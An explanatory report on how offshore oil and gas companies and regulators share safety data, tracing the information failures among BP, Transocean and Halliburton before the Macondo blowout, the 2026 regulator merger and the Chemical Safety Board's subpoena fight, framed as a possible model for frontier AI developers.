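# Offshore Oil and Gas Safety Data Sharing after Deepwater Horizon, and Whether It Suits Frontier AI

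## What safety information do offshore companies hold, and who regulates them?

In offshore safety data sharing, oil and gas companies pass records of accidents, near misses and equipment failures to regulators, statistical agencies, trade bodies and each other. Much of the present American system dates from after 20 April 2010, when the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. New safety rules, an industry safety body and a confidential reporting programme followed. Like offshore companies, each developer of the most capable AI models sees mainly its own failures, and the offshore arrangements are one pattern these developers might copy.

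Nearly all US offshore oil and gas activity takes place on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS), the seabed under federal control beyond state waters. The Interior Department created the present regulator in a July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. According to the order, the government managed nearly 2,000 active leases and oversaw nearly 1,300 structures on the OCS at the end of 2025.

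### How a well is run

The operator is the oil company responsible for a lease or well. It designs the well, obtains the permits and makes the main decisions, but other firms do most of the physical work. A rig contractor owns the drilling rig and employs its crew. A cementing contractor mixes and pumps the cement, and other specialists supply drilling fluid, steel pipe and measuring tools. Contractors worked more than 85 percent of all hours on the OCS between 2010 and 2021, with a share above 94 percent in drilling and 72 percent in production. These figures come from *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), a survey of the public data by the National Academies, which advises the US government on science.

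All these firms face the same hazard, a blowout. Oil and gas deep in the rock are under high pressure and will rush up the well if nothing holds them back. Engineers use several barriers to prevent this.

During drilling, the first barrier is the drilling mud, a dense fluid that the crew pumps down the drill pipe and back up around it. The mud carries out broken rock, and its weight pushes back against the oil and gas. If the mud is too light, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick, but mud that is too heavy can crack the rock and leak away.

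Cement is the next barrier. The crew lowers steel pipe, called casing, into the hole and pumps cement into the gap between the steel and the rock. The cement hardens and blocks a path that gas could take to the surface.

The last barrier is the blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of valves and rams on top of the well. In deep water, the BOP usually sits on the seabed. Some rams close around the drill pipe, and others cut through the pipe and seal the hole. The federal rule, the eCFR's *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components*, requires the equipment to be able to close and seal the well against the highest pressure expected in the operation.

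When one barrier fails, another usually prevents an accident. A blowout happens only when several fail together, as the cement, the crew's monitoring of the well and the blowout preventer did at Macondo. No single company necessarily knows the condition of every barrier. The operator has the well design, the cementing contractor has its laboratory tests, and the rig contractor has the maintenance history of the blowout preventer.

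### What the companies record

Offshore companies keep records of two kinds of danger. Personal safety concerns harm to individual workers from hazards such as falls and dropped objects. Process safety concerns blowouts, fires and releases, such as gas escaping from a pipe. The regulator's figures for 2021, as the National Academies reproduce them, mix the two. They list 164 injuries and 259 incidents with cranes and other lifting gear, alongside 117 fires, 44 gas releases and 4 losses of well control.

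Companies also record near misses, which are events that did no serious harm but could have. For example, a crane might drop a length of pipe onto an empty deck, where it would have killed anyone standing there. Near misses are far less visible to outsiders than accidents, since there may be no casualty, spill or damage to explain.

Safety specialists divide these statistics into lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already occurred, such as the number of oil spills in a year. Leading indicators measure the condition of the defences beforehand, such as the share of planned tests on critical equipment completed on time. The categories overlap. A small gas release is a lagging indicator because it is a failure that has already happened, but it may also be a warning of a much larger accident.

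Injury rates are the oldest and most complete of these statistics, and they are close to useless for predicting a blowout. The causes differ: better handrails and gloves reduce injuries and do nothing for a bad cement job. Blowouts are also so rare that a company can go many years with weak barriers and no disaster. In the government's 2010 fiscal year, which included Macondo, the count of offshore injuries was 220, down from 239 the year before. (The comparison is rough, since the counts ignore hours worked and the government suspended deepwater drilling for part of that year.)

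Long periods without a disaster are misleading in the same way. The National Academies list several disasters in the 1980s, including the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Then 20 years passed before the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009 and Macondo the year after. The Academies conclude that companies do better to monitor how well they manage the processes that prevent major accidents. Nobody can yet convert these leading indicators into a probability of disaster, because other layers of defence stand between one failed barrier and a catastrophe. For now, managers can use them to decide where to look harder.

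### Why companies keep records to themselves

Companies privately generate the information that would help most with process safety, such as records of near misses, failed tests and overdue maintenance. Individual companies do not typically share this data across the industry, according to SafeOCS, the confidential reporting programme for offshore operators.

Companies keep some safety information private partly because they fear lawsuits. A frank internal report that a crew skipped a pressure test can help the next crew, but an injured worker's lawyer can also use it against the company. A report given to a government agency may not stay private, because journalists, competitors and litigants can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act.

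The regulator also enforces the rules and can cite a company for violations. The National Academies describe how it could put an operator with recurring violations on a list for increased oversight and then on a performance improvement plan. A company that voluntarily reports its failures to the regulator therefore risks enforcement action.

Reputation matters especially to contractors, because operators can compare their safety records before hiring them. Some records also contain trade secrets. A report on a failed valve can reveal the pressures in a reservoir, the design of a well or the reliability of a manufacturer's product. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), the federal statistical agency that runs SafeOCS, describes what companies send to its voluntary programme as "sensitive and proprietary". A company that shares its records bears all of these risks, while much of the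 benefit goes to other companies, including its rivals.

### From one regulator to two, and back to one

How much a company risks by reporting depends partly on who regulates it, and the regulator has changed three times since 2010. From 1982, a single Interior Department bureau, the Minerals Management Service, leased offshore tracts, collected the revenue and enforced safety. In May 2010, within weeks of the blowout, the department ordered the bureau broken up. Revenue collection went to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue, and the other work went to a temporary bureau, which the department split in two in 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety rules, inspections and enforcement.

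The reorganisation was meant to separate the officials who wanted drilling to go ahead from those who might have to stop it. Federal investigations had found that the old regulator was too close to the industry and that its structure favoured energy development over safety, according to a New York Times report reposted in beSpacific's *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining* (2026).

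The separation lasted about 15 years. On 3 April 2026, the Interior Department announced that it would recombine the two bureaus (*Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Secretary's Order 3451 on 10 July (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). The order placed all the functions of BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) under one director. Existing regulations stay in force.

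The Interior Department gives mainly administrative reasons for the merger. The two bureaus had separate executives, computer systems and support staff, although many of their offices already shared locations. The order also links the merger to the administration's "energy dominance" agenda, and Burgum told a congressional hearing that it would cut red tape delaying energy projects. The department responds to concerns about the old conflict of interest by saying that revenue collection remains separate, and that reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced its root causes mainly to companies' operational failures, not to how the regulator was organised.

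Donald Boesch, a scientist who co-authored one of the federal investigations, told the Times that the merger could bring back an "inherent conflict of interest" between promoting offshore oil and overseeing its safety. The environmental group NRDC made the same objection in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. On 8 July senior Democrats in Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. In their letter, they asked whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between resource development and safety oversight (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

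Interior's responses do not fully answer this objection. A separate revenue office addresses the conflict between collecting money and enforcing safety, but leasing and safety now share a director. Even when a company causes a blowout, its regulator may also have been badly placed to prevent it. However, it is hard to tell how much the 2011 split alone improved safety, because stricter equipment rules and compulsory safety management were introduced in the same period.

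The order left important details open. It gave the director nine months, until April 2027, to settle the new structure, including the lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspection. Staff numbers may matter as much. In its 2027 budget request, *Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department asked for the equivalent of 874 full-time staff, about a fifth fewer than the two bureaus' 1,101 in 2026, though the request would also end the offshore renewable energy programme.

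The new agency has acted on both oil drilling and seabed mining since July. *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* (Oil and Gas Online) reports that on 3 August the agency proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that by late November it had completed its first sale of a seabed mining lease. Its leadership has also changed. In late August, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that the acting director, Matt Giacona, would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, the company that cemented the Macondo well.

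### Where the records go

Some safety records go straight to the regulator, including audit results for each operator's Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), the documented safety programme that every OCS operator must have. Others go to SafeOCS, where a federal confidentiality law, CIPSEA, protects them. Companies also send figures to two industry bodies, the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) in the United States and the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) worldwide.

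SafeOCS has two compulsory reporting streams. When well control equipment such as a blowout preventer fails, the operator must report the failure to BSEE, the regulator, and to any third party BSEE designates. BSEE introduced this requirement to report to both in 2023. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposed in February 2026 to end the requirement to send BSEE a copy, but the rule in force on 11 August still required both reports. Under the eCFR's *What SPPE failure reporting procedures must I follow*, operators report failures of the fail-safe valves used in production to BSEE only if it has not designated a third party, and SafeOCS collects these reports instead.

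| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Required by law? | Who can see the company's name on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (deaths, injuries, fires, loss of well control) | Operators | MMA, formerly BSEE | Yes | MMA, and the public in the raw data posted online |
| SEMS audits | Operators | MMA | Yes | MMA; published summaries combine the results |
| SafeOCS: well control equipment failures | Operators | MMA, BTS and the manufacturer | Yes | All three recipients |
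| SafeOCS: failures of production safety valves | Operators | BTS and the manufacturer | Yes | Both recipients |
| SafeOCS: Industry Safety Data (near misses and other events) | Participating companies | BTS | No | BTS |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Member companies | COS | No | Published figures are combined |
| IOGP | Member companies | IOGP | No | Published figures are combined |

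## What did BP, Transocean and Halliburton not tell each other before the Macondo blowout?

In April 2010, SafeOCS, the Center for Offshore Safety and the compulsory safety management rules did not exist. The companies drilling the Macondo well relied on contracts, internal reporting and phone calls. BP was the well's operator, Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed its crew, and Halliburton designed, tested and pumped the cement. Two BP supervisors on the rig, called well site leaders, directed the work and kept in touch with BP's engineers in Houston.

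Much of the public record of who knew what comes from the National Oil Spill Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2011. Its findings are in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of its final report, and in the longer, more technical *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The Commission concluded that better management at the three companies, including better communication, would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

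Companies failed to share information internally, with other companies working on the same well, and with the rest of the industry. An anonymous industry database is an obvious remedy for the industry-wide gaps, but it is much less clear that one would help a company communicate with its own rigs or contractors.

### The last day

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and only had to secure the well and leave, so that a smaller, cheaper rig could later prepare it for production. This meant replacing the heavy drilling mud with seawater. Without the mud, the cement at the bottom of the well would be the only physical barrier, because the blowout preventer had to stay open during the work and BP planned to add a second cement plug only afterwards. The times below come from the National Oil Spill Commission.

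| Time on 20 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40 am | The crew and Halliburton's cementers finish pumping the cement |
| 7:30 am | BP decides that the cement job went well and sends home a team that was waiting to examine the cement with acoustic tools |
| 10:43 am | A BP engineer emails the procedure for leaving the well, which the well site leaders have not seen before |
| 5:00 pm | The crew begins the negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement is holding |
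| 8:00 pm | The well site leaders and crew declare the test a success and start replacing the remaining mud |
| 9:01 pm | Pressure in the drill pipe starts to rise when it should be falling |
| 9:40 to 9:43 pm | Mud spews onto the rig floor, and the crew tries to close the well |
| 9:49 pm | The first explosion |

The blowout preventer did not seal the well. The rig burned until it sank on 22 April, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

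### The cement tests

On 9 April the weight of the drilling mud cracked the fragile rock at the bottom of the well, and mud leaked away. BP and Halliburton wanted a cement light enough not to crack the rock again, so they used one foamed with nitrogen, which reduced its weight from about 16.7 to 14.5 pounds per gallon.

Foamed cement works only if the bubbles stay small and evenly spread until it hardens. If they merge or escape, the hardened cement can let oil and gas through. A laboratory checks for this by foaming a sample, letting it set, and weighing the top and the bottom. In a stable sample, both weights match the target. Halliburton's laboratory ran this test four times on versions of the Macondo recipe.

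| Approximate date | Top (target 14.5) | Bottom (target 14.5) | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | Apparently never |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 26 April, six days after the blowout |

The first three tests failed. BP received the results of only one of them before the blowout, as an attachment to an email about a different section of the well. Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who sent it, did not mention the failure, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone at BP examined the figures. The failure was easy to miss because the laboratory reports had no summary and no pass mark.

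BP had reasons to check the foam cement more closely. On the same day, 8 March, its own cementing expert warned a BP engineer that foam posed "significant stability challenges" in a well with oil-based mud. The Macondo team consulted this expert on other matters but did not ask for a review of the foam recipe. The team also thought Gagliano started important tests too late, and had asked Halliburton to replace him. Yet BP did not insist on seeing the final foam test results before pumping began. A BP representative told the investigators, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

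On 17 April Gagliano sent BP two more laboratory reports, neither of which included the failure of 13 April. The laboratory began its last test early the next morning. This time it conditioned the liquid cement at 180 degrees for three hours before foaming it, twice as long as in the previous test. Several cement experts told the National Oil Spill Commission that laboratories should not condition foamed cement in this way at all, and industry experts thought that it biased the test towards a pass. The result, 15.0 at both ends, is at best borderline.

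It is still unclear whether anyone at Halliburton knew this result before the cement went into the well. Halliburton first said publicly that the test took 48 hours, which would mean it ended after the pumping did. Eight months after the blowout, its lawyers said a computer log showed that the test finished by 4:14 pm on 19 April, more than three hours before the cement job started. They did not say that any engineer had read the result by then, and Halliburton refused to provide a witness who could explain the log.

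Halliburton also defends its work by noting that the February recipe contained about twice as much retarder, the chemical that slows setting, as the final one. It says that its laboratory performed the 13 April test incorrectly and that the cement passed the last test. The chief counsel responded that every result Halliburton had by 15 April indicated that the cement would be unstable, so the company should have told BP and redesigned the recipe immediately. Chevron's laboratory later ran nine tests for the Commission with the same kinds of ingredients and could not produce a stable foam in any of them.

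The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, which tried the case, agreed in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that the cement was unstable but found that this did not cause the blowout. It found that the steel casing near the bottom of the well broke while the crew was trying to close a set of valves there, that cement flowed out through the break and settled in the wrong place, and that oil and gas later entered through the same break. BP had argued for a different explanation. If the court is right, a better cement recipe alone would not have prevented the blowout, but a frank warning about the cement would still have given the crew a reason to distrust it when they tested it that evening.

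BP also kept information from its contractors. Halliburton's computer model suggested that the casing needed more than six centralisers, the devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP flew 15 more to the rig, decided they were the wrong type, and used only six. It did not tell Halliburton, whose staff found out by chance on the rig. Gagliano emailed BP to ask whether to run the model again, but nobody replied. A worried technician from Weatherford, which supplied the centralisers, called his supervisor, who told him to defer: "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

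An anonymous industry database would have helped very little with these failures to communicate. BP needed a few test results for one cement recipe before the cement was pumped, from a laboratory it could identify and question. An anonymous record would have arrived too late and without the necessary details. A better remedy is a contract that requires the cementing company to send the operator every test result with its pass mark, and forbids pumping until the operator has reviewed them.

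In 2007, BP hired a consultant, Cemtech, to review another foamed cement job that Halliburton had done in the Gulf. Cemtech reported that the initial recipe had been unstable, and that Halliburton's laboratory reports were hard to evaluate and often incomplete. Other operators could have learned of these problems through a shared database, but BP already knew about them and did not appear to press for improvements.

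### The near miss in the North Sea

Four months before Macondo, another Transocean rig came close to a blowout. On 23 December 2009, the Sedco 711 was working in the Shell-operated Bardolino field, according to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*. Its crew had tested a valve in the well, the only barrier between the rig and the oil and gas, and had declared the test a success. The valve failed while the crew was replacing heavy fluid with seawater.

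Workers saw dark liquid shooting out of the well, and some scrambled to the lifeboats, according to internal Transocean documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal and described in Fox News' *Safety Warning Preceded Gulf Rig Blast*. The crew regained control before the gas ignited, and nobody was hurt. The incident caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million.

In an internal presentation on the near miss, Transocean staff warned that "tested barriers can fail" and admitted that the company's well control manual did not adequately cover this kind of work. They called for high vigilance whenever a crew was down to one barrier, and ended by asking "Are we ready?" On 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout, Transocean sent a blander written advisory to some of its North Sea rigs.

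Transocean itself says that neither document reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. It says it posted a two-page version on 5 April on an internal computer system that the rig's supervisors could use. That version covered only completion, the stage after drilling when a crew prepares a well for production. The National Oil Spill Commission saw no evidence that anyone on the rig had read it.

Transocean argues that the near miss was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened during completion and involved a different barrier. The Commission calls these differences "largely cosmetic", which seems right on the main point. At both wells, a Transocean crew replaced heavy fluid with seawater while relying on a single barrier it believed it had tested.

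A more important difference is that the Sedco 711 crew appears to have had a good test result before the valve failed, while the test at Macondo itself showed a leak. The North Sea warning would therefore not have taught the Macondo crew how to read the test. It would have been most useful in the last two hours, when the men had only the cement to protect them and were busy switching the returning mud between tanks. After 9:08 pm they were also sending fluid overboard, bypassing a flow meter that could have helped them spot a leak.

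This failure happened inside Transocean, which could reach its own rig without an outside database and had already put a version of the warning where supervisors could find it. It still needed someone to see that the lesson applied to drilling crews too, and to make sure that they discussed it before starting similar work. A shared database could have carried the warning to BP and to other rig owners, but the same problem could easily have recurred there. Drilling crews would have had little reason to look for an incident filed under "completion", and would have been more likely to find it if it were filed under the hazard, such as replacing mud with seawater behind a single barrier.

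### The negative pressure test

With the acoustic team gone, the negative pressure test was the only direct check on the cement at the bottom of the well. The crew reduces the pressure inside the well to what it will be once the mud is removed. To do this, they pump seawater into the upper part of the well and close a rubber seal in the blowout preventer so that the seal holds the weight of the mud above it. They then open the drill pipe to release the remaining pressure, close it again and monitor the pressure, which stays at zero if the cement is holding and rises if something is leaking into the well.

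At Macondo the pressure climbed three times. On the first attempt the crew could not get it below 266 pounds per square inch (psi), and when they closed the pipe it rose to 1,262. The crew noticed fluid leaking past the rubber seal, tightened the seal and tried again. This time the pressure fell to zero but then rose to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt it rose from zero to 1,400. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi is roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the well.

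Don Vidrine, one of the two well site leaders, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe that also runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. Both pipes led to the same place, so the readings should have matched. The kill line showed no pressure and no flow for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. The group accepted the passing result from the kill line and set aside the drill pipe pressure.

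According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a senior member of the Transocean crew, attributed the pressure on the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above the rubber seal pressed down on it and passed pressure into the well below. Anderson reportedly told the well site leaders that "this happens all the time". Every industry expert the chief counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the pressure would have disappeared when the crew bled the pipe, and would not have come back.

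The kill line may have shown zero because it was blocked by spacer, the fluid that separates mud from seawater. BP had told its mud contractor, M-I SWACO, to mix 454 barrels of spacer from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Once the material had been through the well, BP could legally dump it in the sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. M-I SWACO had warned BP that the mixture could set in narrow passages. BP's interview notes suggest that Bob Kaluza, the other well site leader, did not realise that the mixture could distort the test result.

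The crew also knew too little about the cement. Many people at BP and Halliburton knew the job had been difficult, with a small volume of cement, slow pumping and few centralisers, but they mostly did not tell the men who ran the test. BP does not appear to have told even Kaluza about many of these problems, although this was his first stint as a well site leader on the Deepwater Horizon.

Nobody on the rig appears to have asked for help from shore before accepting the result. Neither BP nor Transocean required a call, though both expected one if the crew was unsure, and BP's wells team leader in Houston later said he would have expected one given those readings. Shortly before 9 pm, a BP engineer, Mark Hafle, called Vidrine to see how the work was going. Vidrine mentioned problems with the test but said they had been resolved. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen and could have seen the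 pressures. By then the crew had been removing mud for almost an hour, but the first explosion was still about 50 minutes away.

BP and Transocean blame each other for misreading the test. Transocean says its crew members were tradesmen, not engineers, and were not "in any way responsible" for interpreting it. Transocean also disputes the BP witnesses' account of the bladder effect. Anderson and the driller who reportedly agreed with him both died in the explosion, and the well site leaders declined to speak to investigators. The chief counsel found that BP's three witnesses gave consistent accounts and concluded that the men had made the decision as a group.

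The court placed most of the blame for the misreading on BP but also found Transocean responsible, according to a digest of the ruling by the law firm Morrow & Sheppard. The digest lists the timing of the Hafle call as a key point. For the disaster as a whole, the court found BP reckless and the other two companies negligent. It assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, according to Ezel's *Carl J. Barbier*, a profile of the judge.

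A phone call to a sceptical engineer would have helped more that evening than any database. A rule requiring crews to send unexplained readings to shore, and to stop work until someone explained them, would have dealt with the problem directly.

### The well's earlier warnings

BP and Transocean also had an earlier warning from Macondo itself. On 8 March 2010 the well took a kick, and the crew didn't notice for about half an hour. The drill pipe got stuck, and BP had to abandon part of the hole and drill around it. A joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the offshore regulator later found that BP had never looked into why the crew was so slow. Most of the people responsible for watching the well on 8 March were on duty again on 20 April.

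On 20 April the crew again missed the signs. From 9:01 pm the drill pipe pressure rose slowly while the pumps ran at a constant rate. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes to test the returning fluid. The pressure rose by about 250 psi when it should have stayed level or fallen, but nobody appears to have noticed. At about 9:30 the driller saw an odd pressure difference between the drill pipe and the kill line, but he did not close the well. A proper review in March would have examined slow detection, though it is impossible to know whether it would have changed what happened.

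Halliburton's cement had already failed to perform properly on an earlier section of casing at Macondo. Halliburton blamed contamination, an explanation that a BP engineer described as the usual response from a cementing contractor. BP did not question the cement recipe for the final job.

A database could not have made up for these missing reviews. If a company does not investigate its own kick, it can share little beyond the date and the size of the leak. Other companies would learn that a crew had been slow without learning the reason.

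### Lessons that did not cross the industry

The Montara blowout off Australia began eight months before Macondo, lasted ten weeks and had similar causes. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed, the operator had not tested it properly, and the crew had carried on despite trouble with the valves there. The Commission criticises the industry and the international community for not spreading the lessons. Australia's official inquiry did not report until June 2010, and its report became public only that November. A confidential channel might have spread the lessons sooner, since it would not have had to wait for a finding of fault.

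How much difference this would have made is debatable. The Australian inquiry thought the problems at Montara were simple and had well-known remedies, and described the operator's conduct as a failure of "sensible oilfield practice 101". American companies already had relevant statistics. In 2007 the regulator identified cementing problems as one of the most significant factors in blowouts between 1992 and 2006. BP's engineers knew that cement could fail and that this job was hard.

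The Commission nevertheless concluded that the three companies' mistakes "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry" (quoted in Rusch, *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*). It proposed an industry safety institute as part of the solution.

The negative pressure test is the strongest case for shared data. In 2010 the regulator did not require the test, and neither the industry nor the two companies had a standard procedure for it. One independent expert had to consult an academic textbook to find a description. BP's instructions to the rig did not specify what pressures to expect, what counted as a pass or what to do after a failure. Records from many rigs could have helped the industry write such a procedure. They could also have shown whether crews really saw unexplained pressure "all the time", and what had caused it. But this would have worked only if crews had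 reported odd readings from tests they believed they had passed.

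## What were the disaster's investigators allowed to see?

The National Oil Spill Commission could ask for documents and interviews, but it could not force anyone to provide them. When Halliburton refused to send a witness who could explain the computer log of its last cement test, the Commission had to leave the matter open. It relied on notes from BP's own interviews for its account of what one of BP's well site leaders had understood that day.

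Other investigators could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over records.

| Inquiry | Power to compel evidence | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| BP's internal team | None outside BP | September 2010 |
| National Oil Spill Commission | None | 2011 |
| Joint investigation by the Coast Guard and the Interior Department | Subpoenas and sworn testimony | 2011 |
| Transocean's internal team | None outside Transocean | June 2011 |
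| Chemical Safety Board | Subpoenas, which a court can enforce | 2014 and 2016 |

President Obama had created the Commission by executive order, so it needed an act of Congress to get subpoena power. In June 2010 the House voted 420 to 1 for a bill that would have let the Commission compel witnesses, records and correspondence (U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 5481*). The next month Senator Jim DeMint blocked the bill in the Senate, saying he was acting for another Republican (SEJ's *GOP Still Thwarting Spill Panel*). A fourth attempt failed shortly before the autumn elections, a day after the Commission's co-chairs said the lack of subpoena power was hurting their work (Senator Shaheen's office's *Push to empower Obama's spill panel fails again*). One of them, Bob Graham, was still complaining about it when the Commission met to discuss its preliminary findings (Healthy Gulf's *Commission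 Frustrated With Congressional Inaction*).

It is hard to say how much the Commission lost by not having subpoena power. With it, the Commission could have demanded an explanation of Halliburton's log, but it might still have learned nothing from the well site leaders, who could have invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

The joint investigation had the powers that the Commission lacked. Federal law requires the Coast Guard or the Interior Department to investigate every major fire and oil spill on the outer continental shelf and to publish a report. But Interior had regulated the Deepwater Horizon, so it was partly investigating its own work. Internal teams at BP and Transocean could open their own company's files and question its employees within days, but neither team could do the same at the other company. Both companies also faced enormous claims for damages.

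The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had no such stake in the outcome. Congress created this small independent agency in 1990 to investigate accidental releases of hazardous chemicals, mostly at plants on land. The Board recommends safety improvements but cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. It began investigating Macondo at Congress's request, according to ENR's *CSB on Deepwater Horizon*, and soon came into conflict with both the joint investigation and Transocean.

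### Who could touch the blowout preventer

The most important physical evidence was the blowout preventer, which was 50 feet tall and weighed about 300 tons. Salvage crews raised it from the seabed on 4 September 2010. The joint investigation hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification company, to take it apart and test it at a NASA site in New Orleans. *Agencies discuss access to Deepwater Horizon BOP* reported that the Board and the joint investigation were already discussing who would have direct access. When the work began on 16 November, the Board was allowed to monitor it but wanted a larger role.

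On 23 December the Board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wrote to the head of the offshore regulator that the examination of the blowout preventer was compromised. *Macondo well BOP examination compromised, CSB chief tells Bromwich* (Snow, 2010) reports his main complaints. One was that DNV had audited the rig's safety in 2007 and had advised Transocean on blowout preventers. He also said that staff from Transocean, which owned the device, and Cameron, which made it, had "excessive and disturbing access" to it, while the joint investigation denied the Board any meaningful role. He wanted the companies' staff removed from hands-on work, full photographs and video for the Board, and a neutral supervisor, appointed by a court if the parties could not agree on one.

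Accounts conflict over what the companies' staff did during the blowout preventer tests. The Hindu reported that they watched and advised while DNV did the testing. But *Conflict of Interest Questions Raised in Blowout Preventer Testing* (Dlouhy, 2010) cited documents showing that a Transocean supervisor from the Deepwater Horizon had manipulated equipment on the preventer during the tests. Fox News' *Rig owner refuses to honor oil spill subpoenas* reported that DNV lost one Transocean consultant over the dispute. The regulator maintained that the companies had otherwise provided their expertise appropriately, and Transocean called the accusations "totally unfounded".

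The examiners needed help from people who knew the blowout preventer. They could have asked for drawings and written answers, for example, instead of letting a potentially liable company handle the evidence. When the government halted the tests in March 2011, the Board objected because the pods controlling the preventer might have a basic design fault. BP also wanted more testing and asked a federal judge to make the other companies cooperate, according to ABC13's *BP*.

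### Transocean refuses

From mid-2010 the Board asked Transocean for documents on its safety practices, work schedules, rig designs and management, according to gCaptain's *CSB Animation Details Deepwater Horizon Blowout*. It issued two subpoenas that November and three more the following spring, demanding everything Transocean's internal investigators had collected and everything the company had given to the joint investigation. The Board also wanted to question roughly six employees.

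Transocean handed over only some of the material. It said the Board had no authority over the accident, and in December 2010 its lawyer wrote to the Board demanding documents to support that claim. *Transocean Tries To Stop Another Horizon Probe* (Reddall, 2010) described this as an attempt to stop a seventh American inquiry. In October 2011 the company told the government it would not comply, and the government went to court on the Board's behalf.

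Transocean relied mainly on two passages in the Clean Air Act. The Act lets the Board investigate releases into the air from a "stationary source", and Transocean said its rig was a ship. The Deepwater Horizon had no anchors and held its position over the well with thrusters. The Act also bars the Board from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate". Transocean read this as a ban on investigating any marine oil spill.

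The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected both arguments on 30 March 2013, in *United States of America vs. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc*. It found that the rig and the riser, the pipe that connected the rig to the well, together formed a stationary installation. It also found that the Board was investigating the gas that escaped and exploded on 20 April, not the oil spill, which began about two days later when the riser collapsed.

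The court also found that the transportation board had no authority over the accident. The well was about 50 miles from the coast, outside the 12-mile territorial sea. The rig had Swiss owners and a Marshall Islands flag, so it was not legally an American vessel, and it was drilling rather than transporting anything. If Transocean had been right about the Chemical Safety Board, neither of the two independent federal accident boards could have investigated.

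Transocean appealed and asked to withhold the documents in the meantime. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013), three Fifth Circuit judges refused the request. Transocean had told them it had no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public. The judges found it "remarkable" that the company had resisted for about 31 months. They noted that the subpoenas also covered some documents no other agency had seen, and that the Board's lead investigator had sworn the Board needed the withheld material to finish its report. In August 2013 Transocean handed over 280,000 documents.

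The appeal took another year, and on 18 September 2014 the Fifth Circuit ruled for the Board by two votes to one. Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, wrote for the majority that a rig could be a vessel under maritime law and still be a stationary source under the Clean Air Act. The Deepwater Horizon's thrusters were meant to keep it in one place, and it had been at Macondo for about two months.

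The argument over oil spills was about the comma in the Act's phrase "spills, which". In standard grammar, that phrase refers to all marine oil spills, while "spills that" would refer only to those within the transportation board's authority. The majority chose the narrower meaning, which has support elsewhere in the Act. The preceding sentence twice uses "which" to mean "that", and Congress would have had little reason to tell the two boards to coordinate if one of them could never investigate a marine spill.

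Judge Edith Jones dissented, writing that a rig holding its position with thrusters is no more stationary than a swimmer treading water. Jones also thought it unrealistic to separate the gas from the oil, since the same errors brought both up the well. Jones reasoned that almost any offshore oil spill gives off fumes, so the majority's approach would leave the exclusion for oil spills with very little meaning. Jones counted at least 17 investigations of the disaster and saw no gap to fill.

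Jones has a good point about the gas and the oil, because the Board had asked for all the documents Transocean gave to other investigators, whether or not they concerned gas. The argument about the number of investigations is weaker, because an extra inquiry is useful if it is independent of the regulator or re-examines evidence that others misread. On 12 March 2015 the full court declined to rehear the case.

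### What the Board found

The Board published drafts of its first two volumes on 5 June 2014, three months before the appeal ruling. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014) covers the well and the accident, and the second volume covers the blowout preventer. According to CSB (2014), the preventer failed to seal the well because the drill pipe inside it had buckled, for reasons most of the industry did not know about.

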